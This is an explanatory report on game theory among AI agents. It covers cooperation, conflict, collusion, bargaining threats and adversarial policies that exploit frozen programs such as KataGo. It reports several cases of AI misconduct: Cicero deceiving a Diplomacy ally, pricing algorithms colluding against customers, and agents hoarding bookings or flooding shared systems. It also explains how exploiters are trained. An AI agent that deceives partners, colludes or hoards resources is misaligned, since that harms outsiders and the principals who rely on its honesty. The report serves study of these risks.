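# Conflict, exploitation and escalation among capable AI agents

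## Games of pure conflict, common interest and mixed motives

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and messages, with little human input. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use both terms in much this way, though they note that the line between an agent and an ordinary AI system is not always clear. They point out that most research on AI safety concerns whether a single system is robust, whether people can understand it, and whether it does what its principal wants. Meeting all three goals is not enough once agents with different principals interact, because two agents can each serve their principal faithfully and still end up in a damaging dispute if the principals want different things.

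Agents already meet in shared code, markets and restaurant bookings. In one experiment in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws and exchanged notes on a common forum. In markets, firms let algorithms trade assets and set petrol prices. Diners who had booked through ChatGPT filled 190,000 seats via the reservation site OpenTable in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenTable’s ChatGPT Integration Accounted for 190,000 Seated Covers in September* (2026). Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026) reports that British restaurants began to struggle with automated requests at about the time Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the country. Game theory applies to two diners' agents seeking the same table, even if they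 never communicate, because each affects what the other can get.

### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each party's result depends on what the others do. The parties are called players. A strategy is a player's full plan of action, which in a game with one move each is just that move. A payoff is a number that represents how good an outcome is for a player. Suppose two cars, A and B, approach each other on a narrow road with no markings. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

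| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A keeps right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps left, A gets 1 by keeping left and 0 by keeping right, so keeping left is A's best response. A best response is the strategy with the highest payoff, given what the other player does. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. The road game has two equilibria in fixed choices, one where both keep left and one where both keep right, and the payoffs favour neither.

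In games between AI agents, the payoffs normally represent the interests of the agents' principals. But an agent that has picked up a different goal in training is in effect playing a different game from the one its principal has in mind.

The drivers on the narrow road have fully aligned interests. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) calls this pure common interest, meaning that whatever raises one player's payoff also raises the other's. Pure conflict is the opposite extreme, where one player's gain always comes with the other's loss. When the gain and the loss are equal, the game is zero-sum. A penalty kick in football is an example. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, because a goalkeeper who expects a shot to the left dives left, and the kicker then does better to shoot right. In equilibrium, both choose at random with the right probabilities.

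In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees its player a certain payoff whatever the opponent does, so a designer can build an excellent chess program without knowing who it will play. Common-interest and mixed-motive games lack this guarantee. When two strangers meet on a narrow road, for example, keeping left works perfectly if the other also keeps left but is disastrous if the other keeps right.

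Most situations fall between these extremes, in mixed-motive games, where interests partly agree and partly conflict. Suppose the seller of a used car would accept as little as 4,000 pounds and the buyer would pay up to 6,000. Both want a sale at some price in between, but they disagree about which. The sale creates 2,000 pounds of value at any of those prices, and that total is the joint outcome. The price only determines how they divide it. At 4,200 pounds, the seller gains 200 and the buyer gains 1,800. Economists say that an outcome lies on the Pareto frontier if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. Every price in the range is on the frontier, but walking away without a deal is not, because a sale could leave both better off.

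An agent can gain more for its principal while reducing the joint outcome. A selling agent that holds out for 1,600 of the 2,000 pounds might lose three sales in ten. Its principal would then average 1,120 pounds per negotiation, more than the 1,000 that an even split would bring every time. But the average joint outcome would fall from 2,000 pounds to 1,400, leaving the buyers with 280. An evaluation that measured only the principal's takings would rate this agent above one that always agreed to an even split.

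Pure conflict is rarer than its fame suggests. If two players have two moves each and one records only how each player ranks the four outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* notes that the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Adding a third player nearly always creates more, because two of the three can usually gain by joining forces, if only against the third. (Why researchers should study adversarial play all the same is a separate argument.)

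### The prisoner's dilemma

The best-known mixed-motive game, the prisoner's dilemma, dates from 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story, in which a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each a lighter sentence for testifying against the other. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other accomplice, and testifying counts as defecting.

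| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is A's best response either way, and the same holds for B, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. It gives each player 1, although both would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives each of them 3.

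The argument doesn't require either player to know the other's payoffs or bear any ill will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives a version that involves no crime. Bill has a blue cap and would like a red one, Rose has a red cap and would like a blue one, and each must decide separately whether to hand over their cap. Each is better off keeping the cap, whatever the other does, so they fail to make a trade that both want. On this view, the dilemma underlies all exchange, and markets work only where something overcomes it. One solution is a commitment device, which is anything that penalizes breaking a promise or threat, or makes breaking it impossible. If Bill and Rose can sign a contract with a large enough penalty for keeping the cap, handing it over becomes the best response.

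Another argument for cooperating applies more to AI agents than to people. Two agents built on the same model will tend to choose alike. If they are certain to, the only possible outcomes are that both cooperate and get 3 each or both defect and get 1 each, so an agent might reason that it should cooperate because its near-copy will then do the same. Hammond and colleagues trace this reasoning to evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Critics reply that A's choice does not cause B's, so A still gains by defecting, whatever B has chosen. The little evidence available gives reason to be cautious about relying on similarity to produce cooperation. Anthropic reports that in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, agents all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time, which wrecked their rewards.

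### Repeated play

Players who will meet again have something to lose by defecting. How much they have to lose depends on the discount factor, usually written δ, which is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight a player puts on the next round relative to this one. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 in the next round is worth 2.7 now, and the same payoff a round later is worth 2.43. One can read δ as patience or as the chance that another round takes place. John Nash pointed out, in comments on a draft of Flood's account of the experiment, that the two readings are equivalent.

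Suppose both players cooperate until the other defects, and from then on defect for ever. Game theorists call this strategy the grim trigger. A player who goes on cooperating gets 3 in every round, which is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

A player who defects now gets 5 once and 1 in each later round, which is worth

5 + δ / (1 − δ).

Steady cooperation yields at least as much as defection when δ is 1/2 or more. At δ = 0.9, cooperation yields 30 and defection 14, but at δ = 0.25 defection yields more, about 5.3 against 4. The players also couldn't improve on steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other, because payoffs of 5 and 0 average 2.5 per round, less than the 3 each gets by cooperating.

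All this assumes that the players don't know which round is the last. If both know that there are exactly a hundred rounds, neither loses anything by defecting in the hundredth. Both therefore expect defection there, which removes the reason to cooperate in the ninety-ninth, and so on back to the first. Flood and Dresher's colleagues did not play this way, and Nash's explanation was that people cannot reason backwards through a hundred moves. Two agents who could, and who each expected the other to do so, would defect throughout and collect 100 points each, while steady cooperators would collect 300 each.

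Repetition with no known end makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because defecting in every round is also an equilibrium. Results known as the folk theorems show that, if players are patient enough, almost any feasible average payoffs can arise in equilibrium, provided each player gets more than the others could hold it to. The threat of punishment also depends on players recognising past offenders, which people do through memory and reputation. Anthropic observes that agents currently enter a market with no reputation to lose and no colleague who remembers them. For such an agent, δ may be close to zero in practice, however often its principal deals with the same firm.

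### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify the failures of groups of agents by whether the agents share a goal and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal act in incompatible ways. The narrow road is the standard example, and Hammond and colleagues built a version of it. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, now a very old model, on American rules for letting an ambulance through, where drivers pull over to the right, and another on Indian rules, where they pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while untrained copies failed in 2. Each agent was following a good convention, so a more capable agent with the same training and no way to signal might have done no better.

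Conflict, in their usage, is any outcome of a mixed-motive game that falls short of the Pareto frontier. This includes wars and lawsuits, but also overfishing and the unsold car, where nobody fights. Anthropic produced an example of conflict without fighting by having agents manage job queues on a computer system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, each agent polled the system up to 30 times a second to try to get its own jobs in first. In one run, 2.4 million requests led to 117 accepted jobs. Restaurants may be seeing something similar. In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues imagined an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a New York restaurateur who says AI bookings are the most likely to be cancelled.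 This is one owner's impression, and the same owner also blames errors, such as a table for five booked for a party of two.

Collusion is cooperation that harms people outside the agreement or breaks the rules the agents work under. Hammond and colleagues cite evidence that after German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing algorithms widely in 2017, margins rose by 28% where two stations competed. Two sellers who keep prices high are in the top-left cell of the prisoner's dilemma, with 3 points each, but the table leaves out the customers who pay those prices. A high joint payoff is therefore good news only if it counts everyone affected. Repeated play helps cartels hold together in the same way that it helps honest partners keep their agreements.

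The classification leaves out agents that fail through incompetence or weakness, for instance by believing a false message. Hammond and colleagues treat those problems as risk factors that can lead to any of the three failures.

Greater capability should help most with miscoordination. Anthropic's experiments, in which swarms of up to 80 agents wrote a computer game together, show some sign of this. Agents running the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models often wrote changes that clashed, then abandoned them. Newer models got most of their changes accepted, although Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so largely because their agents stayed out of one another's files.

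Conflict and collusion may arise even when agents are doing well at what they are trying to do. Two agents that calculate best responses flawlessly will both defect in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and get 1 each. A capable agent is not necessarily inclined to cooperate. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) found that capability did not predict cooperation even when agents lost nothing by helping. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that shared protocols can cure miscoordination, but that agents will drift into conflict or collusion whenever these benefit them, regardless of safety training. That seems too strong for language models. When Anthropic gave several of its models the same incompatible tasks, some reached truces far more often than others, so inclination matters as well as incentives.

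That inclination is hard to shape, however, because fixing one failure can make another more likely. Anderson notes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents trained to defer to a group are easier to coordinate but also more prone to collude, and that training agents to resist exploitation may make them more combative.

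## Why adversarial play matters even where everyone could gain

Allan Dafoe and colleagues argued in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) that AI research had focused too much on zero-sum games. The field's most famous multi-agent results came from backgammon, chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft. A program that trains on such games never practises making deals, because no deal could benefit both players. Yet in most real interactions, the parties' interests partly conflict and partly align.

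To check whether the famous results were typical, Dafoe and colleagues sorted papers by keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" and counted the citations to them from each field. About 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent research. Sorting by keyword is imprecise, but the count shows that machine learning and reinforcement learning papers cited pure conflict proportionally more than other fields did, even though most of their multi-agent citations were to other work.

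Research leans toward zero-sum games for understandable reasons. They have a clear winner, which makes progress easy to measure, and increasingly skilled opponents provide a ready-made training curriculum, as *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out. Mixed-motive games have no such clear measure of success. Whether the selling agent that held out for 1,600 of 2,000 pounds did well, for example, depends on whose gains one counts. Six years after the original complaint, *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) still finds that benchmarks cover mixed-motive games less systematically than purely cooperative or competitive ones.

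*Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) drew the payoffs of 1,000 two-player games at random and found that very few were close to zero-sum, meaning that the players' total payoff was nearly constant. This is weaker evidence than it looks that zero-sum situations are rare, because real situations aren't drawn at random. An attack on a computer network, for example, is much closer to pure conflict than a typical random game. But firms are likely to want agents for supply chains, joint ventures and licensing deals, which are further from pure conflict.

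### What self-play guarantees

The more technical half of the argument concerns self-play, in which a program learns by playing copies of itself. Self-play needs no human opponents and can generate as much practice as the available computing power allows. In two-player zero-sum games, it also benefits from the guarantee that comes with equilibrium strategies. To see how this guarantee works, suppose the kicker's chances of scoring in the penalty kick are as follows.

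| | Keeper dives left | Keeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker shoots left | 50% | 90% |
| Kicker shoots right | 90% | 30% |

A kicker who shoots left 60% of the time scores with probability 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 90% = 66% if the keeper dives left, and 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 30% = 66% if the keeper dives right. The keeper's choice makes no difference. The keeper can likewise hold any kicker to 66% by diving left 60% of the time. That the two figures coincide is an instance of the minimax theorem, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states as

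max_μ min_ν E[R(μ, ν)] = min_ν max_μ E[R(μ, ν)].

Here μ and ν are the two players' strategies, which may be random, and E[R] is the first player's average payoff. The left side is the most that the first player can guarantee, and the right side is the least to which the second can hold it. The common figure is called the value of the game. A program that reaches an equilibrium through self-play therefore secures this value even against opponents unlike any it met in training. (It may still win less than it could. Against a keeper who always dives left, the kicker would score 90% by always shooting right.)

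Nothing similar is true of the stag hunt, a game with two equilibria in fixed choices. Each of two hunters chooses to hunt either a stag, which they can catch only together, or a hare, which either can catch alone. Dafoe and colleagues give it these payoffs.

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| A hunts stag | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 |
| A hunts hare | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |

Both players hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. One self-play run might settle on the first and another on the second, and each program would be playing a best response to its own copies. If the two programs then met, the stag hunter would get −1.2 instead of the 1 it got in training. In *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, MacQueen and Wright (2023) call this drop of 2.2 the strategy's vulnerability, which is its payoff in training minus the lowest payoff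 it could get against new opponents.

A designer could avoid the risk by making the agent always hunt hare, which guarantees 0. Choosing the option with the best guaranteed result suits chess, but here it means never catching the stag. Hunting stag is worthwhile if the probability that the other hunter does the same is above 1.2/2.2, or about 55%, so a good player has to estimate how likely its partner is to hunt stag.

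In practice, programs trained by self-play can do badly with unfamiliar players. MacQueen and Wright cite DORA, a self-play program for the board game Diplomacy, which did well against copies of itself but poorly against human-like players. Even two runs of the same algorithm that differ only in their random seed can produce programs that play badly together. Yet self-play programs have beaten professionals at poker with several players, where no general guarantee applies. MacQueen and Wright explain this success by arguing that some games with many players are close to a set of separate two-player contests. They prove that self-play is safe if each player's strategy would also be nearly an equilibrium in each of those contests.

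Their three-player game shows why the second condition matters. Two players attack each other, and the third doesn't defend because it sees no danger. This is an equilibrium, but the third player loses to both attackers if they turn on it together. Learning algorithms can also miss the alliances that a third player makes possible. Hughes and colleagues studied a game in which a player who chooses differently from the other two loses outright. One player made the same choice every time. The other two could have allied against it by both choosing the opposite, for a payoff of 1/2 each. Unless they began with that strategy, they learned to copy the third player and got 1/3 each.

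Dafoe and colleagues were right that being good at two-player zero-sum games does not make an agent good at dealing with others, but that doesn't mean agents can do without adversarial skill when a deal would benefit everyone.

### Unconditional cooperation invites defection

Suppose many agents meet in pairs to play the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as before. Each match lasts ten rounds on average, and neither agent knows which round is the last. Some agents always cooperate and some always defect. Others play tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the opponent's previous move. The table gives the average total payoff for the strategy on the left.

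| | Against always cooperate | Against always defect | Against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Always defect | 50 | 10 | 14 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 | 30 |

In a population of unconditional cooperators, everyone earns 30 per match until a defector arrives and earns 50. If the agents' owners switch to whichever strategy earns most, defection spreads until there is nobody left to exploit and everyone earns 10. A population of tit-for-tat players resists defection for the same reason that the grim trigger does. A defector earns only 14 per match against them, while they earn 30 from one another.

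Tit-for-tat can also spread among defectors if enough of the population plays it to begin with. Let x be its share of the population, with defectors making up the rest. A tit-for-tat player averages 30x + 9(1 − x), and a defector averages 14x + 10(1 − x). Tit-for-tat does better when x exceeds 1/17, or about 6%. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues give a general formula for this threshold in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*. With these payoffs and n rounds on average, it comes to 1/(2n − 3). At a hundred rounds, about half a percent of the population is enough. At three rounds tit-for-tat needs a third, and at two or fewer it cannot spread at all, so it cannot take hold among agents that deal with a stranger once and leave no record.

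The formula assumes a very large population. In a smaller one, a single tit-for-tat player can pass the threshold by luck, and Nowak and colleagues prove that selection can favour this. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* puts the chance that one such player eventually takes over a population of 100 defectors at only 1.3%, in a version of the game with somewhat different payoffs. For a newcomer whose strategy had no effect on its earnings, the chance would be 1%.

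Tit-for-tat also has weaknesses. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other retaliates, and they take turns exploiting each other, each averaging 2.5 a round, until another mistake breaks the pattern. A slower problem, described in *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015), arises when everyone cooperates. Tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation then both earn 30, so unconditional cooperators can become more common by chance. Once they make up more than four ninths of the population, a rare defector averages more than 30 and defection can return. In *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection*, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005) found such cycles in their model, with populations passing through all three strategies.

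As an objection to Dafoe and colleagues this achieves little, because they don't recommend unconditional cooperation and they count punishment among the things that often sustain cooperation. As a warning to developers it is more useful. A fleet of agents that has met only honest partners performs equally well with and without the ability to retaliate, so an ordinary evaluation would not detect its loss. Only a test with a defector in it would. (Defecting every time is also a crude form of attack. The next section covers subtler ones, such as extortion.)

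Software agents do not reproduce, but their owners replace those that earn little, and training can reward whatever earns more. That is enough for a model of breeding populations to apply, provided owners respond only to earnings. An owner who feared a lawsuit or a bad reputation might not switch to a defector.

### Threats that nobody carries out

Adversarial play can also settle the terms of a deal that both sides then keep. Suppose agents A and B have 100 units to divide and get nothing unless they agree. What each gets if bargaining fails is its disagreement payoff, here 0. Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem*, assumed two parties who were equally skilled and knew each other's preferences. He asked what division would satisfy a few conditions, among them that it should waste nothing and treat parties in identical positions alike. Only one rule does so. It picks the division that maximises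 the product of the two parties' gains over their disagreement payoffs. If A receives x, and the disagreement payoffs are a and b, that product is

(x − a)(100 − x − b),

which is largest at x = 50 + (a − b)/2. When a and b are both 0, the parties split the 100 units evenly. If A's disagreement payoff rises to 40, A gets 70 and B gets 30. In effect, A first takes the 40 that it could have had anyway, and the two then halve the remaining 60.

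A could also gain by threatening B. Suppose A's disagreement payoff stays at 0, but A can threaten to do 40 units of damage to B if the talks fail. B's disagreement payoff is then −40, and the formula again gives A 70. The threat can be worth making even if carrying it out would hurt A. If it would leave A at −10 and B at −40, A would still get 65.

| A's disagreement payoff | B's disagreement payoff | A's share | B's share |
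|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| 0 | −40 | 70 | 30 |
| −10 | −40 | 65 | 35 |

The joint outcome is 100 in every row, and nobody carries out a threat. A researcher who looked only at joint outcomes or broken agreements would judge the four negotiations equally successful. To explain why B accepted 30, the researcher would need to know what B expected to happen if it refused.

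Threats work this way only if B believes them, and A has no obvious reason to spend 10 units punishing B once the talks have failed. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory so that the parties choose their threats before they bargain. Mao (1993), in *Commitments to Threat Strategies in Nash Bargaining*, observes that Nash's model simply commits the players to their threats, although committing is in principle voluntary. Abreu and Pearce, in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that credibility is much less of a problem when the parties deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts. Agents that can bind themselves in code may have another way to make their threats credible, which the section on disputes discusses.

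Another objection is that the 40 units in the second row may not improve A's share. If A can collect them only by walking out and selling to somebody else, B can ignore the threat, because A is unlikely to leave a deal worth 50 for one worth 40. The split then stays even. On this account, an outside offer matters only when it beats the deal on the table, and experiments with human bargainers have given this view some support. The 70/30 split fits better when A receives the 40 for as long as the dispute lasts, like a supplier whose other customers keep paying during the talks. A designer who wants to predict what an agent will concede therefore needs to know which kind of alternative each side has.

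Real bargainers also lack the full knowledge that Nash assumed, and an agent that overestimates its position may hold out until the deal collapses. In a model by Rasmusen (2020), each side chooses how tough to be, and toughness always brings some risk of a breakdown. Threats then reduce the expected joint gain as well as changing how it is divided. The section on unequal agents covers measurements of how much language models lose in this way.

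### Skills that serve both purposes

Dafoe and colleagues raise a further difficulty with their own programme, which is that the skills agents need to cooperate also help them exploit each other. An agent that understands its partner can propose a deal that suits both, but it also knows where the partner is weak. Honest negotiation requires sending messages that others believe, and that skill is also very useful for lying. Commitment can also be used both ways. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each may swerve. In their version, both get 1 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. If one driver can commit to going straight, the other does best to swerve. This prevents a crash, but compared with both swerving, the committed driver gets 0.5 more and the other driver gets 0.5 less. If both commit to going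 straight at once, they crash and both get 0.

Diplomacy, a game in which seven players compete for control of Europe, is a good place to observe these skills. *Equilibrium Finding in Normal-Form Games Via Greedy Regret Minimization* (2022) classes it as a zero-sum game that still involves cooperation, since players need allies to make progress. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves simultaneously, and no promise is binding. Programs had reached human level in a version without messages before anyone built a program that could negotiate.

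Meta's Cicero, announced in November 2022, played the full game of Diplomacy, including negotiation. Over 40 online games against people, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than once. One component predicted the other players' moves, partly from their messages, and chose Cicero's own. A language model then wrote messages to fit the plan. The designers kept the planning close to how people play because self-play alone tends to produce conventions that people don't share, as it had with DORA.

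Meta also tried to make Cicero honest by tying its messages to the moves it intended at the time, but it still misled people. A 2023 survey of AI deception by Peter Park and colleagues describes a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea, then promised to defend England if anybody attacked there. Diplomacy players expect to be lied to, and Cicero is an old, specialised system, so the episode is poor evidence about how today's agents treat their business partners. But Cicero needed much the same abilities to deceive England as to keep Germany on its side, and it is hard to see how Meta could have trained it to keep an ally without also making it able to deceive.

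Dafoe and colleagues answer that broad gains in cooperative skill should still do more good than harm. They argue that gains in cooperation add up, while gains in coercion largely cancel out if everyone makes them, much as two chess players who both train end up about as well matched as before.

The bargaining example partly supports this. If A and B can each threaten 40 units of damage, both disagreement payoffs are −40 and the split returns to 50/50. But if talks break down and both carry out their threats, they are now 180 units worse off in total than with a deal, up from 100 without the threats. Dafoe and colleagues reply that destructive capabilities often cancel out too, through deterrence, and they point to the restraint of leaders with nuclear weapons. But those cases are few, and they involve human leaders who had years to learn caution. The capabilities also cancel out only if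 both sides improve together, and if only A gets better at threatening, B ends up worse off.

They also suggest favouring skills that lean towards cooperation. An agent can ignore cheap talk, meaning messages that bind nobody and have no direct effect on payoffs, if listening does it no good. A contract needs every party's consent, whereas one party can make a threat alone. Communication and contracts are sensible places to start, but neither reliably prevents harm. England could have ignored Cicero's messages but chose to believe them. And requiring consent protects only the parties to a contract, so firms could all agree to fix prices at their customers' expense.

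## How an agent exploits an opponent's fixed habits

Suppose a player of rock-paper-scissors picks rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The winner of a round gains a point, the loser loses one, and a tie scores nothing. An opponent who watches for long enough will notice that rock comes up most often and play paper in every round. Paper beats rock in half the rounds, ties in a quarter and loses to scissors in a quarter, so the opponent gains 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 of a point per round on average.

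Exploiting a more complicated agent takes the same steps. The exploiter observes the agent or queries a copy of it, computes or trains a best response, and collects the gain for as long as the agent keeps its habits. An agent's exploitability is the most it can lose in this way, relative to the value of the game. In the notation of the minimax theorem, a strategy μ has

exploitability(μ) = v − min_ν E[R(μ, ν)],

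where v is the value of the game and the second term is what μ earns against the opponent that hurts it most. Rock-paper-scissors has a value of 0 and the rock-lover's worst result is −1/4, so its exploitability is 1/4. A player who picks each move a third of the time has an exploitability of 0.

An ordinary tournament could easily miss the difference between the rock-lover and the equilibrium player, since both average 0 against opponents who choose at random. Exploiting the rock-lover is risky, because someone who always plays paper will lose a point per round if the rock-lover notices and switches to scissors. The safest target is one that cannot change, such as a trained model whose developer has frozen it for release.

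In large games nobody can compute exploitability exactly, because that means working through every position. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, put the limit at about the size of a simple form of two-player poker, which has 10¹⁴ decision points, compared with about 10¹⁷⁰ in Go. They instead train an opponent solely to beat the agent under test. This gives a lower bound on exploitability, since a better opponent might win more. In a toy poker game small enough to check, the trained opponent found 93% of one agent's true exploitability. Head-to-head play revealed far less, as a near-equilibrium player won only 0.72 points a game from the same agent, when the best response would have won about 2.4.

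Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues point out that a superb chess program with one losing line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, so it helps to record how much training the exploiter needed as well.

### Weak players that beat strong ones

In machine learning, an agent's policy is its strategy, and an adversarial policy is one trained to make a particular victim fail. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained such policies against simulated humanoid robots that had learned by self-play. Because the victim's policy stayed fixed, the attacker could treat the victim as part of the environment, like gravity, and use an ordinary single-agent learning algorithm.

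In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of the time. The adversarial blocker won 86% of the time, after training for less than 3% as long as the runner had. It lay on the ground in contorted positions throughout, and the runner failed to reach the line even though it could easily have gone round the blocker.

To find out why the adversarial blocker beat the runner, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's real position from the runner. The runner then did worse against a normal blocker but won 99% of its games against the adversarial one, so the attack had depended on what the runner saw. A blocker that lay still or moved at random won less than 1% of the time, so strange behaviour alone was not enough.

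These robots were not very good at their games, so stronger agents might not have such gaps. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The researchers could run KataGo's neural network on any position but could not see inside it. They trained their program on games against a frozen copy of KataGo, and when the program looked ahead, it predicted its opponent's moves with KataGo's network rather than its own.

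The first attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while it was behind on points. The researchers added a rule to stop this and trained again. The second attack lured KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captured the group. For most of the game KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and often this estimate fell only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than any human. At ten million positions, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

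The attacker loses to amateurs, who lose to professionals, who lose to KataGo, yet the attacker beats KataGo, so no ranking by strength can describe all four. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attacker's strategy from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Other people have since used it to beat several other leading Go programs. An attacker can therefore study a public system and use what it learns against a private one.

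The guarantee for self-play in zero-sum games did not apply to KataGo, because KataGo had not reached an equilibrium. A program that trains against itself meets only opponents that play as it does, so it may never learn to evaluate positions that such opponents don't create.

### Attempts at defence

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions with ring-shaped groups. The original attack soon stopped working. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the patched program, and the attacker's win rate recovered to 47% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

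In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. For one, they ran nine rounds in which an attacker found a weakness in a copy of KataGo and the copy then trained against it. For the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a vision transformer, which relates distant points directly. The table shows the results of attackers trained against each defended program.

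| Defence | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (network of May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The two defences that relied on extra training worked well against attacks KataGo had already faced. But new attackers found variations on the ring that look much the same to a person, and one found a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. A human expert could carry out several of the attacks by hand. The transformer result suggests that the convolutional design did not cause the weakness, which makes self-play a more likely cause.

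The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker won 81% of its games against the nine-round defender when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Over the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues' attackers used 18 times as much computing power as their defenders. If attacks could be found with less computing power, a developer might therefore be able to train against enough of them to remove the remaining weakness.

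Both KataGo papers proposed replacing self-play with practice against a varied population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* reports a test of this in what appears to be a fighting game. Programs trained against populations were generally harder to exploit than one trained in single-player mode, but a dedicated exploiter eventually won more than half its games against every program. People could also beat the programs fairly consistently with a defensive posture and well-timed low kicks.

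Fixed habits also hurt agents in cooperative games. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) studied a cooking game in which two agents share a score. Any partner could ruin that score by refusing to cook, so the paper's method looks for partners that play sensibly but still expose a weakness in the agent. One agent scored 240 with a copy of itself but 4.6 with such a partner, because it assumed the two would always move clockwise around each other.

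An agent that is strong on average can still lose badly to an opponent built to exploit it. A rating averages an agent's results over the opponents it has met, whereas its exploitability depends on how it would do against the most damaging opponent anyone could build. Go should have been a favourable case for resisting exploitation, because players have few ways to interfere with each other and the programs are far better than any human, though Wang and colleagues allow that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

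### Are language models fixed targets?

Unlike KataGo, a language model can adjust to an opponent during a match. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), models played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against 240 classic strategies. They did at least as well as the best of these, and adapted quickly when an opponent changed strategy halfway through. That would be harder to exploit than a simple habit of playing rock too often. But the way a frozen model adapts is also fixed, so anyone who can query the model can practice against it.

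In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), an OpenAI model playing the bluffing game Liar's Poker had an obvious habit of never using its option to rebid. The researchers suspect that adaptable humans would easily beat such models in games with several players, because the models give away information, but they did not test this.

Language models can also be poor exploiters. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 mini what it expected its opponent to do, then compared its move with the best response to that expectation. In games with two actions, the best response would have raised its expected payoff in 8.5% of trials. With three actions the figure was 28.1%. The model had often done the work of predicting its opponent and then failed to use the prediction. (Attacks that work through the content of messages are a separate matter, which a later section covers.)

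### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

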